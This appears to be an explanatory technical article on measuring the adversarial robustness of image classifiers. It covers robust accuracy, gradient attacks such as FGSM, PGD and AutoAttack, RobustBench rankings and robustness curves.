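# Why robust accuracy is an unreliable way to compare adversarial robustness

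## What robust accuracy measures and how it is estimated

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. For image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. In practice, researchers report the share that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack, and they rank models by that figure. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly.

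Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The gap comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to cause an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network mislabel it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Simpler models had shown the weakness earlier, and the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. The best-known image, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in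 Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint to notice.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that a robustness claim without a threat model is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. If the attacker may change anything, for example, they can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and any accurate classifier will change its label.

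An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as a malware author who needs a detector to label the program harmless. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box". Robust accuracy figures normally assume a white-box attacker. This is pessimistic, but a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the reverse does not hold.

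A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker's perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm, though usually called one) counts how many values changed. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker raises four of the values by 0.1 each and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation has size 4 in ℓ0, 0.4 in ℓ1, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

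The perturbation budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the threat model permits. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The budget is meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

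The two CIFAR-10 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids, so robust accuracy under one norm can't be converted into robust accuracy under the other. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 3,072 values by 8 brightness steps out of 255, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can shift a single value by about 127 steps, roughly sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

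Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms. Carlini and colleagues call norm-based threat models highly limited, but defend them on the grounds that they are precise enough to test and that a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

### The exact quantity, and why nobody computes it

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and let the test set contain $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ whose norm is at most ε. Then

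$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is what makes the second measure strict. An image scores 1 only if every permitted perturbation leaves the label correct, and one bad perturbation among astronomically many brings it to 0. Making no change is also a permitted perturbation, so an image that the model gets wrong from the start scores 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

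Random testing is not a substitute for finding that minimum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. An attacker needs to find only one failure, but a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching one.

Nobody can check every perturbation either. Even if each of the 3,072 values could move only in whole brightness steps from −8 to +8, one CIFAR-10 image would have $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid enumerating them. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Once the on-or-off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear program can determine whether that piece of the input space contains an adversarial example. But if $k$ units could be either on or off, there are up to $2^k$ patterns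 to check, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the computation needed for a complete check as exponential in the number of such units.

Complexity theory suggests that no method will get around this in general. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers the closely related question of whether every input in a region keeps the network's outputs within set bounds, and classifies it as co-NP-complete. In co-NP problems, a "no" answer has a short proof. A single adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the classifier once. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, in general, that an image is robust.

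*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, that no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network, even after random noise is added to every weight. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the weights having exact values.

These theorems describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The *Reluplex* method proved several properties of aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs each. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge. Exact robust accuracy is impractical to compute for most models that people want to compare.

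### Searching for a bad perturbation

So researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The main tool is the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output fits the correct label less well. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how quickly. An attack uses this gradient to adjust the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

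The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best move under an ℓ∞ budget, since thousands of imperceptible changes would all add to the loss. One network in the original experiments mislabelled 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, the loss is not linear, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

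Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one big one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a reference point for the field, the ℓ∞ attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
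3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep it a valid colour value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the label. If it is still correct, the attacker can start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

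$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

For example, a colour value might be 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. A random start moves it to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other 3,071 values have also moved, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM is PGD with no random start, a single round and a step equal to the whole budget, so it cannot reverse direction partway.

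The difference shows up directly in the score. Mądry and colleagues attacked one and the same CIFAR-10 network, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in several ways:

| Attack | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
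| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network has one true robust accuracy at this budget, and all five attacks are estimates of it. They range over 40 points. The lowest is the best estimate, for a reason that has nothing to do with taste: every attack gives an upper bound. When an attack succeeds on an image, the matter is closed, because the bad perturbation exists. When it fails, the image may be robust, or the search may have missed. The survivors therefore include all the truly robust images plus an unknown number of undetected failures, and a stronger attack can only remove images from the second group. (The standard network with a robust accuracy of 0% is the happy exception, so to speak. An upper bound of zero is exact.)

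For the same reason, when several attacks are used, an image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, computes its score this way.

Because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose an attack leaves one model at 50% and another at 45%. Their true robust accuracies could be 30% and 44%, which would reverse the ranking. Trusting the measured ranking requires assuming that the attack came about equally close to the true value on both models. Mądry and colleagues offered some evidence that PGD comes close. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the runs for each image ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated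 perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Only a proof for each image, the basis of certified accuracy, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Gradient masking is the classic reason for the bound to be far above the true robust accuracy. A model's gradients are masked when they vanish or point in useless directions, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. An attacker may still find these examples by querying the model without using gradients or by building them on a similar model, as Carlini and colleagues explain.

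Most of the models in such comparisons use adversarial training as their defence. At each training step, an attack such as PGD perturbs the training images, and the network learns to give the perturbed versions their original labels. This tends to lower clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found that the adversarially trained models were 7.59 points less accurate on average.

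### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

That loss of clean accuracy varies from model to model, and it feeds straight into robust accuracy, since an image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure under attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives this as the reason to prefer the attack success rate, the share of attempts on which an attack succeeds. The usual version counts only images that the model labelled correctly to begin with. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, write out how the measures fit together:

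$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

Suppose we test two models on 100 images. Model A labels 90 correctly, and 45 of those stay correct under attack. Model B labels 60 correctly, and 40 of those stay correct. The attack has made 45 of A's 90 correct answers wrong, and 20 of B's 60.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
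| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 40% | A |
| Success rate over initially correct images | 50% | 33% | B |
| Success rate over all images | 55% | 60% | A |

The rows describe the same models and the same attack. A is the better choice for someone who must run one of the two systems under attack, because it gives more correct answers both with and without the attacker. The 50% and 33% success rates measure how often the attack overturns a model's correct answers, but they refer to different images. The 60 images that B labels correctly may be the easy ones, and A might do just as well on those. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, even though its clean accuracy is only about 10% on ten equally common classes. Comparing A and B on the images that both label correctly would at least ensure that the two rates refer to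 the same images.

The fourth row is included because some published work uses that denominator. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by all inputs, so its untargeted success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, whereas *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) starts with only the correctly classified images. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports two rates, one per input and one per altered version of an input. If an attacker tries ten versions of each image and exactly one of the ten succeeds, the per-input rate is 100% and the per-version rate is 10%.

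An attack's success rate is almost impossible to interpret without its denominator, and estimating it from the drop in accuracy is risky too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), success rates estimated this way were on average 3.09 points lower than those counted directly, across 36 models and 19 attacks, because some attacks had accidentally turned wrong answers into right ones.

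Robust accuracy is always a fraction of all the test images, but it also depends on three choices that the score doesn't show. The first is the attack, including its settings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the order of defences can change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. The second is which label counts as correct. The formula above uses the label of the original image, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also list definitions that use the true label of the perturbed image or the model's own prediction on the original image. These definitions nearly agree if the model is accurate and the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows. The third is the task, because the score applies to a classifier with one particular list of labels, even when other systems will reuse most of the same network for other tasks.

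## The case for one standard attack at one perturbation size

The attack is the easiest of these three choices to agree on. If everyone uses the same attack with the same settings, nobody can raise their own model's ranking by choosing a weaker attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack for this purpose.

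Before there was a standard attack, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, choosing the attack's step size, number of steps and number of restarts. Many defences looked strong until somebody else attacked them. Croce and Hein report that even researchers who tried to follow the testing guide by Carlini and colleagues could overstate robustness, and they blame the lack of a test that works without fine-tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack therefore keeps its settings fixed for every model, dataset and norm. Its creators recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

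### Four attacks with different weaknesses

Two of the four attacks are repaired versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size α, but the best step size differs between models. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shortens it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 rounds, it checks progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far, so the later rounds refine the best result of the earlier, wider search.

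Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the usual cross-entropy loss for every attack. APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models.

The loss can also make an attack fail. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by accident if it makes all the logits larger. Suppose the logits for a picture of a cat are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 3 for "frog", which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. If we multiply all three by 1,000, the probability rounds to 100% and the gradient vanishes. The model still gives every image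 the same label as before, so the same perturbations still fool it.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The cat picture has a DLR of −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3), or about −0.29, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change it. The DLR is positive only when the model mislabels the image.

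AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted version of DLR, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class. Targeting can make a large difference. On one defence, the untargeted attack left 48.41% of images correctly classified, while the targeted attack left 35.93%. AutoAttack still includes cross-entropy partly because it worked best against defences that contain randomness.

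The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can still work when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

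Results for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 show why they wanted all of these. Each figure is the percentage of test images that a network still labelled correctly.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network by Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
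| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

The network in the top row looked nearly unbreakable when tested with APGD on cross-entropy alone, but APGD with DLR broke it on every image. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack did best. For bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks together broke more images than any one of them alone, because they succeeded on different images. Across the deterministic models in the study, APGD with DLR was at most 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

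The extra attacks may add nothing on an ordinary adversarially trained network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, as one would expect without gradient masking.

### What happened to the published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original researchers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. For defences that contain randomness, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 computations at the same point. AutoAttack gave a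 lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine of these cases, by more than 10 points in seven.

Some of the original papers used only a subset of the test images. The choice of images may partly explain small differences, but it can hardly explain a drop of 30 points.

The old ranking changed under AutoAttack because some figures dropped much more than others. In 2019, adversarial interpolation training had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, the highest of the 25 results that Croce and Hein checked at that size. A model that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images had a reported 62.5%. AutoAttack reduced the first figure to 36.45% and the second to 59.53%.

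| Measurement | Adversarial interpolation | Training with unlabelled images | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 68.7% | 62.5% | Interpolation |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 61.74% | Interpolation |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 66.63% | Interpolation |
| FAB | 38.99% | 60.12% | Unlabelled images |
| APGD, DLR | 37.54% | 59.54% | Unlabelled images |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 36.45% | 59.53% | Unlabelled images |

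Adversarial interpolation went from leading by 6.2 points to trailing by 23. Even the older network by Mądry and colleagues did better, at 44.04%.

The table also shows that sharing an attack is not enough. If the whole field had agreed on APGD with cross-entropy, everybody would have put these two models in the wrong order. The case for AutoAttack therefore depends as much on the variety of its attacks as on its being standard. Both final figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. But for the original order to be right, the model trained with unlabelled images would need a true robust accuracy below 36.45%, meaning AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the test images. RobustBench still lists 59.53% as the lowest known accuracy for that model.

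### How RobustBench keeps score

RobustBench turns this one-off check into a permanent ranking. To keep AutoAttack reliable, Croce and colleagues restrict which models may enter:

- The output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. This excludes defences that round pixel values to a few levels, for example.
- The model must give the same output each time it receives the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it blurs the definition of robust accuracy, since one image may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
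- The model must not run an optimisation procedure of its own while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues think that defences that break these rules without offering a proof of robustness often just make gradient-based attacks harder and add little real robustness. They concede that the rules could discourage research in some directions and say that they will relax them when reliable standard tests exist. So the ranking covers only the models for which AutoAttack is likely to be accurate, and a defence's absence from it is no evidence that the defence is weak.

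Each list uses a single norm and budget, and the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-100 is 8/255, the same as for CIFAR-10. A single budget gives each model one score and one rank, and lets the test match the threat the models trained against. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing models under threats they had not trained against, using excessively large perturbations, and averaging results over several attacks. Adding a weak attack to such an average makes a model look more robust. The drawback of a single budget is that two models can rank differently at another budget or norm.

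Perturbation sizes can differ even within one list. Several older CIFAR-10 entries were tested at 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, and the ranking marks them with a note.

RobustBench's maintainers also run AutoAttack themselves instead of leaving the test to the defenders, and entrants must provide a public paper and the trained model. The maintainers may temporarily accept a score without the model, but they label it "unverified" and can remove it later. Repeating the test changes the score little. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four different random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points. One such evaluation of a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

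Retraining the model changes the score more than rerunning the attack does. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports an average of 50.45% for its own training method over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, about ten times the variation from rerunning the attack. Its lead over the best published fast method is 0.46 points. A RobustBench entry is one trained model, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two entries is weak evidence of which training method is better.

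AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these rules, and RobustBench has two ways to deal with that. The first is an automatic warning, which appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should normally do worse than attacks that do, and a drop this large means the gradients are probably misleading. The k-Winners-Take-All defence prompted this rule. Its paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

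RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence. It publishes both the AutoAttack score and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any valid attack has reached, and ranks models by the best known figure. A valid attack can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, so a new attack can only lower a model's score, and nobody has to argue about whose attack was fairer. Adaptive attacks alone would be a poor basis for a ranking, however, because they take expert time and differ from model to model. Croce and colleagues point to RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on outside attacks and did not receive enough of them.

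### The leading models

In the table below, the leaders for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and for CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench's rankings in April 2026. The other two rows come from its catalogue of downloadable models, which may omit a few ranked models.

| Images and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
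| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR, a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Progress measured this way has been large. The network by Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th on the first list, almost 30 points behind the leader. But the leader is much bigger and was trained on far more images, so its rank does not prove that its training method is the best. For this reason, RobustBench marks models that used extra data.

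Some of the gaps are tiny. On ImageNet, the runner-up has 59.56% robust accuracy, 0.12 points behind the leader. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so that is a difference of six images.

MeanSparse, second on the main CIFAR-10 list, is a component that its developers added to the first-place network after training. The combination scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the original network. An adaptive attack that replaced the component with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, which suggests that MeanSparse made the network slightly less robust. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the network it builds on. Bunzel, going by the AutoAttack scores, calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, while RobustBench ranks it second. The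 automatic warning missed both MeanSparse results.

Of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. The gap is at most 0.13 points for 11 of them, and 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points for the other five. The network with the 7.08-point gap contains a neural differential equation, and it falls from fifth place by AutoAttack score to sixteenth by best known accuracy. These counts support using AutoAttack, but they probably understate its errors, because they can't include errors on models that nobody has attacked by other means.

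Certificates, which prove a minimum robust accuracy, offer a more independent check. One CIFAR-10 network on the list has a proved minimum of 32.24%, and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the attack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the proved minimum is 93.32% and the AutoAttack figure is 93.96%. Both networks were specially trained to make such proofs possible, and this training left the CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. AutoAttack may therefore be less precise on the models at the top of the list.

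AutoAttack is still in everyday use, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. But Bunzel's July 2026 survey counts 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 ranking, none of them published after 2024.

### Conspicuous attacks and larger images

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistic because it changes images so much that a simple detector could reject nearly all of them. They also argue that the problem grows with image size.

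Their detector breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, and a standard classification method then learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. One version sees only the image. A stronger version also sees the network's internal responses. Lorenz and colleagues then measured how often an attack both fools the network and escapes detection:

$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate}\times\text{share of attacks that the detector misses}$$

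On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled their network on every image, but the stronger detector missed only 0.33% of the attacked images, so AutoAttack's success rate under detection was 0.33%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, also fooled the network on every image, and the same detector missed 47% of its images, about as many as guessing would miss. With a smaller perturbation budget, AutoAttack fooled the network on fewer images, and its success rate under detection with this type of detector stayed below 19% at every budget tested.

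Robust accuracy records only whether a damaging perturbation exists within the budget, not how easy it is to detect. (Whether the true label always survives such a perturbation is a separate matter.) Detectability would be a serious problem if the score were meant to predict how often attacks succeed against a guarded system. Suppose DeepFool can fool a network with a change of 1/255, and AutoAttack fools it on the same image with a change of 8/255. The first perturbation is harder to spot, but either one proves that the network is not robust on that image at 8/255, so the score is the same.

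In these experiments, the detector was trained on examples of the attack it had to catch, while AutoAttack had no information about the detector and was not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector would look for a perturbation that fools both it and the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues' figures suggest that this is possible. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 still fooled the network every time, and the detector that uses only the image missed 47% of the attacks. The stronger detector missed only about 7%, so a good detector might be worth having. Its owner should then test it together with the classifier, using an attack aimed at both. Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in use. They consider norm-limited attacks realistic where someone can submit a digital image directly,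 but much less realistic in the physical world.

The point about image size is stronger, because the same ℓ∞ budget is a different test on a larger image. At 8/255 on ImageNet pictures, the share of successful attacks that escaped the image-only detector fell from 11% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4.33% at 64 by 64 and 0.67% at 128 by 128. This is partly because a larger picture gives the attacker more values to change. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 6.96 at 128 by 128 pixels, four times the figure for a CIFAR-10 picture.

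This problem also arises within RobustBench's ImageNet list, because the models on it take inputs of different sizes. Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to all of them, treat input size as a design choice, and admit that the searches are not fully comparable. None of this shows that the ranking would change with resolution. Lorenz and colleagues tested a single architecture without adversarial training, so they had no defences to rank. The question is also hard to settle from the existing lists, because the leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models differ in architecture and training as well as in image size.

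## The case for comparing whole robustness curves

Even when all the images have the same size, the definition of robust accuracy gives no reason to prefer a budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls the choice of budget and norm "somewhat arbitrary" and proposes measuring robustness at every budget instead of one. The ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows, and measuring at a single budget can't show this.

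In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Just over half, twelve papers, gave results at only one budget, while five gave them at a handful and five over a wide range.

### From one budget to all of them

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model mislabel image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the model gets the image wrong from the start. An image survives a budget of ε exactly when $d_i$ is larger than ε, so the curve is

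$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i > \varepsilon\right]$$

It starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

A minimum-norm attack searches for $d_i$ directly. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is of this kind. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also turned APGD into one. On each image it works roughly like this:

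1. Use the gradient to estimate how far away the nearest wrong label is, and take that distance as the first limit.
2. Take an ordinary APGD step within the limit.
3. If the model now mislabels the image, keep the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the limit toward its size. If the label is still correct, widen the limit.
4. Repeat, changing the limit by less and less, and return the smallest perturbation that worked.

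One run of a minimum-distance attack gives a distance for every image, and those distances give the whole curve. An attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used a binary search over budgets to get curves from such attacks. With either kind of attack, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

Suppose we have two models and five test images, and the smallest successful perturbations, in units of 1/255, are as follows.

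| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Model B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 21 | 10 |

Counting the images whose distance exceeds each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

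At 8/255, A gets twice as many images right as B, but at 12/255, A gets none right and B still gets two. The curves cross at 10/255, so neither model is more robust at every perturbation size.

If we want one number for a whole curve, the obvious candidate is the area under it, and this area turns out to be something familiar. Image $i$ adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve until the budget reaches $d_i$, and nothing after that. Up to some largest budget $E$, it therefore contributes a strip of width $d_i$, or of width $E$ if $d_i$ is larger:

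$$\int_0^{E}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^{E}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i>\varepsilon\right]d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i,E)$$

When $E$ is at least as large as every $d_i$, the area equals the mean minimum perturbation, which is 8 for model A and 10 for model B.

### Crossings in trained networks

Risse and colleagues found crossings between real CIFAR-10 classifiers, all small networks with the same architecture. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy under ℓ∞, their results for four ways of training a robust network are:

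| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Maximum margin with adversarial training | Maximum margin for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. These networks were weak by current standards, and at least one was trained against perturbations of only 2/255, so the bottom row tests it well outside that range. Still, papers of the time used all three budgets.

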